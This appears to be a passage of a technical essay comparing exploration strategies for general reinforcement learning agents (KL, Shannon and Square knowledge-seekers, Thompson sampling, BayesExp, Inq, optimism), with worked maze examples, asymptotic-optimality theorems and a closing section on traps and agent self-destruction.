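Ent(ξ) measures how unpredictable the next percept is for the agent now. The sum measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, and the rest comes from noise.

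For a visit to a tile of probability w, the mixture expects a payout with probability θw. Only the hypothesis that puts the dispenser on that tile leaves any noise, since the others are certain of an empty visit. Writing h(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p, the expected gain is

h(θw) − w·h(θ).

The table gives the values in bits for a tile with w = 0.25.

| Payout probability θ | Unpredictability now, h(θw) | Noise, w·h(θ) | Expected gain |
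|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The agent learns roughly sixteen times as much from a visit when the dispenser always gives a reward as when it gives one a tenth of the time (θ = 0.1). At θ = 0.1, the agent will usually find nothing even where the dispenser is, so an empty visit is weak evidence about its location.

A single visit can also make the agent less certain. Suppose there are two tiles, and the agent gives one a probability of 0.9. If θ = 0.75 and the agent visits that tile and gets nothing, the probability falls to 0.69. The agent has correctly learned that it was too confident, but the entropy has risen from 0.47 to 0.89 bits, so the information gain is −0.42 bits.

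The expected gain is still positive, at 0.18 bits averaged over both outcomes, because there is a 67.5% chance of a payout that would remove all the uncertainty. The expected gain can never be negative, because KL divergences never are. Aslanides and colleagues treat zero as a lower limit on this agent's utility when they scale it for the planner. That limit is correct for the first percept under a uniform prior, when entropy is already at its maximum, but the two-tile example shows that utility can fall below zero later.

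### Agents that seek surprise

AIXIjs has three knowledge-seeking agents. The KL agent, which Orseau and colleagues introduced, uses information gain as its utility. The other two come from Orseau's earlier work and get their utility from percepts that the mixture considered improbable:

- The Shannon agent's utility is −log₂ ξ(e), so its expected utility is Ent(ξ).
- The Square agent's utility is −ξ(e), so its expected utility is −Σ ξ(e)².

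The Shannon agent therefore maximises the first term in the formula for expected information gain, without subtracting the noise. In a class of deterministic environments there is no noise to subtract. Every hypothesis predicts each percept with certainty, so a percept can surprise the agent only if it does not know which hypothesis is true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that the Shannon agent and the KL agent have the same goal in that case.

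This connection fails when observations are noisy. If one tile in a 50-tile maze shows heads or tails at random on each step, the Shannon agent expects 1 bit of utility from every step there, compared with 0.11 bits from its first step on an ordinary untried tile. The Square agent expects −0.5 from the coin tile and −0.97 from the untried one. Both agents prefer the coin tile and always will, because every toss is as unpredictable as the first. The KL agent's hypotheses all assign equal probability to heads and tails, so it expects to gain no information from the coin.

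Aslanides ran this experiment with a richer noise source next to the starting tile. The source produced random percepts from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. The KL agent explored normally, but the Square and Shannon agents stayed to watch the noise instead of exploring. He built the maze to defeat those two agents, so the result shows that noise can trap them, but not how often it would in other environments.

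The KL agent ignores the source partly because it has been told that the source is random. An agent that thought the sequence might have a pattern could learn from watching it, at least until it had ruled out the likely patterns.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the Shannon agent goes wrong even though every hypothesis determines which percept will come. Their environments, like computer programs, can stop without returning a percept. One action returns a percept only 10% of the time, but that percept identifies the true hypothesis. The other action returns a percept half the time, but always the same one. If the agent does not rescale the probabilities to make up for the missing percepts, it values the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second and learns nothing. After rescaling, the first action is worth 1 bit and the second is worth zero, so the agent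 chooses the first.

### Curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s dealt with the same problem. An agent rewarded for every prediction error will watch noise forever. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions, which amounts to progress in compressing what it has observed. A new pattern is rewarding only until the agent has learned it. Noise gives no lasting reward because the agent can't learn to compress it.

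Aslanides describes the Shannon agent as closely related to this kind of curiosity. Both use bits as their unit, but a learner that seeks progress would respond to a noise source more like the KL agent does.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) use two forms of curiosity to train language models on mathematics. The model gets one bonus for answers to which it assigns low probability and another when several estimates of an answer's value disagree. The first resembles the Shannon agent's utility. The second is nearer to the KL agent's, because disagreement is a sign that there is something to learn. The paper reports better results on competition problems than from the same training without the bonuses. But the model is also rewarded for correct answers, so the result supports adding curiosity to a reward without showing whether curiosity could replace it.

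### How much of the maze the agents explore

Aslanides compared the three agents in the standard maze with two kinds of belief. In one, the agent knows the map and that there is exactly one dispenser, as in the running example. In the other, it treats every tile independently and has to learn the layout as well as the number, positions and payout probabilities of the dispensers. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation over 50 runs.

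| Agent | Independent tiles | One dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

With one dispenser, the first payout removes all of the KL agent's uncertainty, and the entropy falls to zero. No action can reduce it further, so every action has the same value. The program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders the maze aimlessly. If it finds the dispenser early, it may take a long time to reach the parts it has not seen, which is why its results vary so much between runs.

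The Square and Shannon agents stop exploring at the same point for a different reason. Once they know where the dispenser is, its payouts are the only thing in the maze they cannot predict, so they stay on its tile. The KL agent's lead of about 11 points with one dispenser is therefore due at least in part to its random walk, as Aslanides acknowledges. The percentage of tiles visited is also a poor measure of success here, because a KL agent that found the dispenser on its first step and never moved again would have fully achieved its goal.

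The results with independent tiles are better evidence. Finding one dispenser gives the agent no information about the other tiles, so the KL agent still has a reason to visit them. It covers more than 90% of the maze in the first 100 steps on average, and its results hardly vary. It also keeps learning from tiles it has already visited. If a tile has been empty on v visits, the agent's probability that it really is empty is (v+1)/(v+2), which is 67% after one visit and 92% after ten.

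In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the KL agent had come across the dispenser by step 36. It kept exploring, and by step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information.

The gap between the Square and Shannon agents comes partly from planning. The tree search has to scale utilities by the range they can take. The Square agent's utility lies between −1 and 0, but the Shannon agent's has no upper limit, because −log₂ ξ(e) grows without bound as a percept becomes less probable, so the designer has to guess a maximum. If the guess is too low, the agent seeks out extremely unlikely events. If it is too high, the scaled differences between actions become tiny, and the planner's bonus for rarely tried actions dominates the search.

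### Why the surprise-seekers earned more reward

The dispenser's noise also partly explains why the Square and Shannon agents earned more than the Bayes-optimal agent. If another tile in the maze had been noisier than the dispenser, these two agents would probably have earned almost nothing.

This explains why they stay, but not why a reward maximiser should do worse, since it also stays once it finds the dispenser. A possible reason is that surprise gives the planner more information during the search. In a simulated future, the reward maximiser loses 1 for an empty visit to any tile, so only the rare simulated payouts show that untried tiles are better. For the Square agent, empty visits show this too, because early in a 50-tile search they give it about −0.985 on an untried tile and −0.996 on one it has tried once. This is a conjecture, and the reward maximiser's failure to improve with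 more simulations is evidence against it.

### Facts of no use

An agent that ignores noise can still learn trivia. Suppose a plaque in a side corridor shows 20 fixed digits that have nothing to do with the dispenser. If every sequence is equally likely, reading the plaque yields 66 bits, whereas finding the dispenser among 50 tiles yields 5.6. If both were equally easy to reach, the KL agent would go to the plaque first. A reward maximiser would assign the plaque no value, because the digits would not change where it goes next.

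Information and reward can also favour different choices in the search for the dispenser itself. In the two-tile example, the tiles have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If θ = 1, a visit to either tile reveals where the dispenser is, so both yield 0.47 bits and the KL agent is indifferent between them. If θ = 0.75, the likely tile yields 0.18 bits and the unlikely one 0.30. An empty visit to the likely tile would leave the agent unsure where the dispenser is, while an empty visit to the unlikely one would raise the other tile's probability to 97%. A KL agent that plans only one step ahead therefore starts with the tile that has only a 10% chance of holding the dispenser. A reward maximiser starts with the likely tile, where a payout is nine times as probable.

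A defender of the KL agent can reply that facts, unlike noise, run out. The agent learns nothing more from the plaque after reading it once. This helps in a small maze, but a large world may contain more trivia than an agent could ever learn. The designer could also leave the digits out of the hypothesis class, as Aslanides did with everything except the dispenser's location in his first model. The agent then pursues only useful facts, but only because someone has already judged which facts are useful, which is much of the purpose of a reward.

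The better reply to this objection is that usefulness depends on the task, which sometimes nobody knows yet. If someone sends an agent to map a building and decides later what to use the map for, the agent would be wrong to skip a corridor just because it holds no reward today. Being able to predict the results of untried actions is valuable in such a case. The objection does hold when the reward is known from the start, as in the standard maze, where an agent that walks away from the dispenser is not doing the task it was given.

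### Adding reward and information together

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, keeps both goals. It scores a plan by adding two terms:

value of a plan = E[log₂ P(o)] + expected information gain.

Here o is an observation, and P is a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Both terms are in bits, so they can be added directly. Researchers usually reverse the signs and call the result expected free energy, which the agent minimises.

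In the two-tile example, suppose P gives a payout a probability of 0.99 and an empty visit 0.01. A payout is then worth log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, more than an empty visit. This outweighs the small difference in information, so the agent goes to the likely tile. It would start with the unlikely tile only if a payout were worth less than about 0.21 bits. The stronger the agent's preference for payouts, the less reward it will give up for a bit of information.

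In a 2019 paper on curiosity and goal-directed exploration, Schwartenbeck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information an agent may want in this framework: the current hidden state of the world and the rules by which the world produces observations. In the maze, the dispenser's location would be a hidden state and its payout probability would be one of the rules. An agent that already knows θ can learn only the hidden state, while an agent with independent tiles can learn both.

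If the planner simulates changes in its beliefs, the sum of the reward and information terms counts the value of information twice, as any exploration bonus would. But many active inference programs score fixed sequences of actions that do not react to what the agent observes along the way. In these programs, the information term gives the agent a reason to explore that the reward term leaves out.

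With ten tiles, the agent should make a detour of up to four steps to read the signpost. A planner that scores fixed sequences and adds one unit of reward for each bit it expects to gain would, with 20 steps available, accept a detour of 19, leaving one step to use what it had learned. Reducing the bonus to about 0.16 per bit gives the correct limit. But with 50 tiles, where the correct limit is 24 steps, the bonus has to be about 0.09, so no single bonus per bit is right for both mazes.

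De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, address a different problem, the amount of computation needed to calculate these scores. They show that an agent can find the plans by standard approximate Bayesian inference if its model includes extra priors for its preferences and for gaining information. This could make the method practical for larger problems, but someone still has to decide how strong the preferences should be.

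## The case for adding exploration to a Bayesian agent

Another way to get more exploration is to keep reward as the goal and add a rule that makes the agent explore from time to time. Researchers justify such a rule by asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent should eventually do as well as one that knew the true environment all along, as long as it gave that environment some probability at the start. Bayes-optimal agents do not always have this property.

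### Three versions of the guarantee

Let μ be the true environment, V*_μ the value of the best policy for it, and V^π_μ the value of the agent's policy π, both counted from the current step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing each value by the total remaining discount weight keeps the values in the same range. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that the guarantee would be trivial without this division. The weight on future rewards shrinks over time, so any two policies would end up with nearly the same value.

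The gap V*_μ − V^π_μ is what the agent gives up by following its own policy from now on. The versions of asymptotic optimality differ in how the gap has to vanish as the step number t grows:

- Strong: the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected gap goes to zero.
- Weak: the average gap over all steps so far, (1/t) Σ (V*_μ − V^π_μ), goes to zero with probability 1.

An agent that meets the strong version is also weakly optimal and optimal in mean. Neither of these two weaker properties implies the other, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, because they allow different mistakes. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so the average gap shrinks to zero and the agent is weakly optimal. But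 the gap is at least 1 − γ on every one of those steps, no matter how late, so the agent is not optimal in the strong sense or in mean. An agent that is optimal in mean can keep making large mistakes forever only if they become less and less probable.

All three versions describe the limit. None of them says how long the agent may take to get there.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop too early

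Orseau proved his theorem in 2010. The later form in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies to every hypothesis class that contains all computable environments. For any Bayes-optimal agent with such a class, there is an environment in the class where, from some step onwards, the agent's value stays 1/2 below the best possible. The agent fails there even though it gave that environment some probability from the start.

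The environment in the proof can be pictured as a maze. The agent stands on a tile that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, next to the entrance of a one-way corridor. While the corridor is barren, it gives no reward and eventually leads back to the tile. At some point it may turn rich, and then it gives a reward of 1 on every step. The agent can't tell from the entrance whether the corridor is barren or rich. A barren corridor also gets longer as time passes. A trip that starts at step t lasts until only 1/t of the discount weight is left. With γ = 0.99, a trip that starts at step 100 takes 459 steps, and one that starts at step 1,000 takes 688.

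Suppose that at step 100 the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the corridor is rich. Entering it has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 0.10. Staying on the tile is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for staying, so what the agent sees there cannot change the 10%. When it repeats the calculation later, entering is worth slightly less because the trip has become longer, so the agent never finds out whether the corridor is rich.

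That is one agent with one set of beliefs. To cover every prior that gives these environments some probability, the proof argues by contradiction:

1. Assume that the corridor is barren for ever and that the agent nevertheless enters it infinitely often. Each time it sets out, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, because the trip uses up the rest of the discount weight.
2. A Bayesian agent eventually learns the value of its own policy. Its estimate of that value must therefore also approach zero on later and later trips.
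3. The hypothesis "barren for ever" is true and predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. Under this hypothesis, staying is worth 1/2. The agent's best option is therefore always worth at least w/2 by its own estimate.
4. The estimate cannot approach zero and also stay above w/2. So the agent enters the corridor only a finite number of times, and there is a last trip.
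5. Now take a second environment, which is identical until after that last trip, when the corridor turns rich. An agent that stays on its tile gets the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the second, it collects 0.5 for ever when it could have 1.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent correctly estimates what its own policy earns, decides that this is good enough, and stops collecting the data that could change that decision.

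An older theorem of Hutter's shows that Bayes-optimal agents are strongly optimal if, roughly, their history contains enough exploration for some policy to do nearly as well as possible in every environment in the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that readers have often misunderstood this theorem, because the result depends on which policy produced the history. A Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally when its data comes from a policy that explores enough, but it may not when it has only the data it chooses to collect. This suggests changing how the agent gets its data while leaving its beliefs and goal alone.

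### Why the strong version needs randomness

An agent in the corridor world can never safely stop testing, since the corridor could start giving high reward after any test. In other environments, the reward lies at the far end of a long path, and taking a step or two reveals nothing. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon.

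This is a problem for a deterministic agent, which always takes the same action after the same history. If it keeps testing a barren corridor, then each time it is about to set out, its value is almost 0.5 below the value of staying. This happens infinitely often, so the gap does not converge to zero. If it stops testing, it fails in the environment where the corridor later becomes rich. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

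A random agent can avoid the dilemma because its value is an average over what it might do next. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. It explores about 12 times in the first 100,000 steps. But at step 100,000, the chance that it starts exploring in the next 299 steps (an effective horizon at γ = 0.99) is only about 0.3%, so the expected loss is small and keeps shrinking.

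### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, named after a 1933 paper by William Thompson, is the simplest of the added rules. The version for general environments works as follows:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis for an effective horizon H_t(ε_t), and keep updating the weights meanwhile.
3. Draw again.

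The designer chooses a schedule of numbers ε_t that falls towards zero. As ε_t falls, the commitment gets longer. With γ = 0.99, it lasts 299 steps at ε_t = 0.05 and 459 steps at ε_t = 0.01.

In the corridor world, an agent that gives the rich corridor a 10% probability will draw that hypothesis once in ten draws on average. When it does, it walks in and finds out whether the hypothesis is true. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs stays on its tile for ever.

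*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every environment in a countable class. The prior must give each environment in the class a positive weight, but the theorem needs no extra condition on how the agent discounts. The reason is easiest to see without noise. If the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts more reward than the true environment gives, it acts on the hypothesis, gets less than it expected, and learns that the hypothesis is wrong. If the hypothesis predicts too little reward, acting on it may teach the agent nothing, because the environment may behave as predicted along that path. But the true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it, or something close to it, and then earns more than the pessimistic hypotheses allow. With noise, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck,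 so the thesis uses a different, statistical proof.

Thompson sampling does not meet the strong version, because of the commitment in step 2. The thesis gives an example in which a valuable path takes two steps to reach and may be locked. If the path is permanently locked, the best action after the first step is to turn back, but the agent goes on because it has committed to a hypothesis under which the path is open. At that moment its value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best. This bound is only about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, but it never shrinks, and the agent makes the same mistake infinitely often. Drawing a new hypothesis on every step might solve this under strong assumptions about discounting, though according to the thesis it would probably be very inefficient in practice.

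The thesis proves that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean but leaves open whether it is weakly optimal, although Aslanides and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both describe it as weakly optimal.

Thompson sampling also places no value on reading signposts, because under any single hypothesis the agent already knows where the reward is. In the earlier ten-tile example, a Bayes-optimal agent reads the signpost first, but a Thompson sampling agent goes straight to whichever tile it has drawn. This does not matter in the long run, since the agent finds the reward anyway, but it can waste much of a short search.

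### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Lattimore developed in work on general reinforcement learning published in 2013 and 2014, switches between the Bayes-optimal agent and the KL agent, which seeks only information. It normally acts as the Bayes-optimal agent, but before each action it calculates how much information it would expect to gain by following the KL agent's policy. If the expected gain is above a threshold ε_t, it follows that policy for an effective horizon H_t(ε_t) and then checks again. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

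Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in every environment in the class if the effective horizon does not shrink as the agent ages and H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t.

The ratio in the second condition can be understood as a limit on time spent exploring. The agent cannot expect to gain more information in total than the entropy of its prior. With 50 equally likely tiles, that is 5.6 bits, so at a threshold of 0.1 bits it can expect at most 56 bursts of exploration. Each burst lasts 230 steps at γ = 0.99, for a total of about 12,900 steps. At a threshold of 0.01 bits, the limit is 560 bursts of 459 steps, or about 257,000 steps. The threshold therefore has to fall slowly enough for these totals to become a negligible share of the agent's life. Such a schedule always exists if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition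 because the horizon does not grow with age.

BayesExp uses no randomness, so it cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments. It also loses a lot of reward during its exploration bursts, because it ignores reward until the effective horizon is over.

In return, BayesExp explores more completely than Thompson sampling. It learns to predict the results of all policies, whereas a Thompson sampling agent tries only policies that would be best under some hypothesis. This helps with the signpost, which BayesExp reads whenever the expected information is above its threshold. But BayesExp would also interrupt its search for the dispenser to read the plaque of 20 meaningless digits, which a Thompson sampling agent would not do.

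### Inq

Cohen and colleagues introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, to meet the strong version. Inq also combines the Bayes-optimal agent with a search for information, but it decides at random on each step whether to explore and never commits to finishing an exploration it has started.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan for the next m actions, including how to react to what happens on the way, that has the highest expected information gain G. On each step, Inq may take the first action of a new expedition or the next action of one that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. For each of these options the probability is

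min { 1/(m²(m+1)), ηG },

where η is a constant that the designer sets. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The probability of exploring is therefore proportional to what the agent expects to learn, up to a cap. The caps for all the options add up to exactly 1, so the probabilities always make sense.

To finish an m-step expedition, Inq has to choose it again at every step. The table shows how rare this is for longer expeditions, even when the expected gain is high enough to reach the cap.

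| Length of expedition | Highest chance of taking its next action | Highest chance of choosing it on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 steps | 1 in 12 | 1 in 144 |
| 3 steps | 1 in 36 | 1 in 46,656 |
| 6 steps | 1 in 252 | about 1 in 256 trillion |

The real chances are somewhat higher, because different expeditions may call for the same action, which may also be the Bayes-optimal one. Cohen and colleagues accept that the method may seem inefficient, but they use it because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would plummet infinitely often. Such drops rule out the strong version for Thompson sampling.

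They prove that Inq is strongly optimal under three conditions:

- The true environment is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight.
- The prior has finite entropy. For the class of all computable environments, they ensure this by making the weight of ν proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some small positive ε, which penalises complex environments slightly more than AIXI's prior does.
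- The horizon is bounded. For any small share of the discount weight, some fixed number of steps covers everything else, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting satisfies this.

The proof relies on the limited amount of information in the prior. As long as some m-step expedition remains informative, Inq has a positive chance of completing it and using up some of that information. The expected gain from the best m-step expedition must therefore go to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it. Inq then has almost nothing to learn from any m-step plan, so it must already predict the results of every such plan almost correctly. By that time it nearly always takes the Bayes-optimal action, which is close to the best one if its predictions are accurate far enough ahead.

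Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent could meet the strong version in all computable environments if its horizon grew without limit. They note that no computable policy can meet it across that class. Inq is therefore a theoretical standard, like AIXI, unless the class is small enough for a program to run it, such as the finite list of hypotheses in the maze.

### Optimism

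An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible. It then either gets a high reward or finds out that the hypothesis is wrong. Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed in papers from 2012 to 2015 that optimistic agents can also be asymptotically optimal. In the corridor world, an optimistic agent assumes that the corridor has turned rich and goes in, even if it considers that improbable.

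When θ = 1, the plausible hypotheses are easy to identify, because one empty visit rules out a tile. The optimist then tries the nearest remaining tile, since a nearby dispenser would give reward soonest. When θ = 0.75, no number of empty visits rules out a tile, so the designer has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the agent drops a hypothesis once its likelihood is less than 1% of the best hypothesis's likelihood. Each empty visit multiplies this ratio by 0.25, so the agent stays for four visits before it moves on. A Bayes-optimal agent would usually have tried other tiles in that time. Lowering the cut-off makes the agent less likely to abandon the right tile through bad luck, but lengthens its stay on every wrong one.

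### The agents in the maze

Thompson sampling has a guarantee that the Bayes-optimal agent lacks, but it did worse in the standard maze. Aslanides and colleagues found that the Thompson sampling agent, with the standard six-step planning horizon, earned a low average reward that varied a lot between runs.

They give two reasons. First, if a hypothesis puts the dispenser on a particular tile, the best policy under it is to go there and wait. An agent that draws a tile two steps away visits it five times in a row before drawing again, although the first empty visit has already cut the tile's odds by three quarters. A Bayes-optimal agent would use most of those steps to try other tiles.

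The other reason is that the planner's simulations cannot reach a dispenser more than six steps away. If the agent draws such a location, every simulated future scores equally badly, and the agent moves more or less at random until the next draw. This must happen often, because even in a 10×10 grid without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner, so 72% of the first draws would be out of reach. Walls make many of the routes longer.

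Changing the planning horizon m to reduce one of these problems makes the other worse. The program uses m in place of the effective horizon, so m determines both how far the agent can see and how long it stays committed. A larger m brings more of the drawn locations within reach, but it also makes the agent wait longer on every wrong tile.

The difference narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues raised the horizon m to 10 and gave each agent 100 milliseconds per action instead of a fixed number of simulations. Thompson sampling benefits from a time limit because it plans with one hypothesis, while the Bayes-optimal agent has to update up to a hundred at every simulated step. But the horizon and the type of limit changed together, so the result does not show which change narrowed the difference.

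Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They kept the standard settings, except that they ran each agent in 10×10 and 20×20 mazes and made each reward worth 1 instead of 100. They set Inq's constant η to 1 because values up to 1 had worked well. In the smaller maze, Inq performed about as well as the other two agents. In the larger one, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling.

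Cohen and colleagues think the larger maze hurt Thompson sampling because more of the drawn locations were beyond the planning horizon. This is consistent with the geometry of an open 20×20 grid, where 93% of tiles are out of reach from the corner. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest untried tiles, because those tiles offer information even when the planner finds no reward within its horizon.

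The comparison does not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it cannot show whether adding exploration helped. The maze would also be a poor test of this, because an agent searching for a single dispenser has no lesser reward to settle for. The 20×20 maze with several dispensers would be a better test, because the Bayes-optimal agent settled for a poor one there. Runs of a few hundred steps also cannot confirm or refute a theorem about behavior in the limit.

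### What the added exploration costs

Someone who thinks maximising expected reward is enough can accept all these theorems and still reject the added rules. The Bayes-optimal policy by definition has the highest expected reward under the agent's own beliefs, so no exploration rule can improve on it by that measure. In the corridor world at step 100, entering is worth 0.10 and staying 0.5, so a rule that sends the agent in lowers its expected reward by 0.4.

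*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has an example in which the loss is much larger. There are n + 1 levers. The first always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the other n gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. If ε is small, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever. A Thompson sampling agent never pulls the first lever, because it is not the best lever under any single hypothesis, and tries the others one by one. With n = 100 and ε = 0.005, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.5 over the first 100 steps compared with an agent that knows the right lever, and the Thompson sampling agent loses about 50.

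After that, the Thompson sampling agent loses nothing more, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.005 per step. Their totals are equal after about 10,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, rewards that far away have practically no weight, so an agent that discounts this way is right to ignore them. A designer who wants a high total over a long period may disagree, and a theorem in the thesis supports that view. It concerns regret, the undiscounted reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its average regret per step goes to zero, provided that the environment lets it recover from mistakes, which an environment with traps does not. The discount weights must also stay positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling has this guarantee.

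Whether to add exploration also depends on how far to trust the prior. Suppose someone builds many corridor worlds and makes the corridor rich in one out of ten. The agent's 10% is then a real frequency, the Bayes-optimal agent earns the most discounted reward on average, and added exploration wastes reward. But if the 10% is only a convenient guess, there may be no set of worlds over which the agent does best. The thesis calls asymptotic optimality the only nontrivial and objective standard for general environments, because it does not depend on the prior. But it also notes that an agent can behave arbitrarily badly for any finite time and still meet this standard.

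The two standards conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can get the guarantee while giving up almost no expected reward. According to the thesis, if the hypothesis class contains the mixture itself, as AIXI's does in its usual technical form, a Thompson sampling agent can give the mixture a prior weight of, say, 99%. That weight never changes, so the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99% of its draws and remains asymptotically optimal in mean. But the agent takes longer to explore. In the corridor world, it would draw the rich corridor once in 1,000 draws instead of once in ten. If each draw commits it for 299 steps, it would take about 300,000 steps on average to enter that corridor.

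## The case for limiting exploration

In the corridor world, exploring at worst wastes time, because a barren corridor always leads back to the starting tile. Other environments can contain traps, which are states that the agent cannot leave and that give low reward. An example is a pit in the maze that subtracts 10 from the agent's reward on every later step. People who want to limit exploration argue that an agent should leave some things untried if it does not know where the traps are.

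Asymptotic optimality does not capture this concern because it compares the agent's value with the best value available from its current position. Every policy earns −10 per step in the pit, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal from then on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) objects to the standard for this reason and instead compares the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from the same start. By this measure, an agent in the pit falls further behind the mentor with every step.

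### A tile that may be a trap

Suppose that an untried tile pays 100 per step for ever with probability p, is a trap paying −10 per step with probability q, and is otherwise empty. An empty tile pays −1, and so does waiting. Entering is better than waiting if

100p − 10q − (1 − p − q) > −1,

which simplifies to 101p > 9q. The agent therefore stays out only if a trap is more than about eleven times as likely as a prize. Ordinary Bayesian planning already contains some caution, and how much depends on the payoffs and on the prior. The table shows how the limit moves over a long future, ignoring the few steps it takes to leave an empty tile.

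| Trap pays per step | Waiting pays per step | The agent stays out if a trap is more than |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 11 times as likely as a prize |
| −1,000 | −1 | 0.10 times as likely |
| −10 | 75 | 0.29 times as likely |

In the last row the agent has already found a dispenser, so it has more to lose and less to gain.

The first row allows a lot of risk. Suppose there are many such tiles with independent contents, and the agent keeps trying them until it finds a prize or a trap. Close to the limit, it ends up in a trap about 92% of the time. Searching still has the higher expected reward, because a prize gains 101 per step and a trap loses only 9, but a designer with one agent and one world may not want to take that risk.

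The calculation also needs values for p and q, which come from the prior if nobody has tried the tile. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI's prior determines whether the agent avoids traps or heads into them. An agent whose prior leads it to expect traps everywhere may not move at all.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous. They had designed Inq, the strongly optimal agent, a year earlier. They prove that if an agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment, then any event, in particular the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

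The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value must not approach 1. The agent may keep receiving individual rewards of 1, as long as they don't come to fill almost the whole effective horizon.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a situation that a program could recognise and that keeps recurring, such as standing at a certain junction. Take any computable plan of m actions from there, however foolish.
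2. Start with m = 1, and suppose that the agent takes this action at the junction only a finite number of times. Construct a second environment that is identical to the true one, except that taking the action once more brings a reward of 1 on every later step.
3. The agent never takes the action again, so it gets the same percepts and behaves the same in both environments. In the second, a value of 1 is one action away each time it reaches the junction, while by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1.
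4. The gap in the second environment therefore never vanishes. But that environment is computable, so this contradicts the agent's optimality. The agent must take the action infinitely often.
5. The same argument then covers the next action of the plan, and so on until the agent has carried out the whole plan infinitely often.
6. If each attempt has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1−ε)^N. At ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

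The proof has to build up the plan one action at a time because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a permanent reward of 1 that starts a hundred steps from now is worth only 0.37, which may be less than the agent already gets.

Here, an agent is "incapacitated" when destruction is not accessible to it. Destruction is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that for a capable agent in the real world, incapacitation would mean a huge loss of ability, and they compare it to a mental hospital taking away its patients' pens. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never could destroy itself. It also does not suit an agent in the standard maze, which has no traps. The theorem is alarming only in environments where an agent could still be destroyed for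 as long as it keeps its abilities.

A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous situation to recur on a positive share of all steps. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all end up destroyed or incapacitated, even where the No Heaven assumption fails. Both theorems concern behavior in the limit, so an agent might work safely for a thousand years before it tries the fatal plan.

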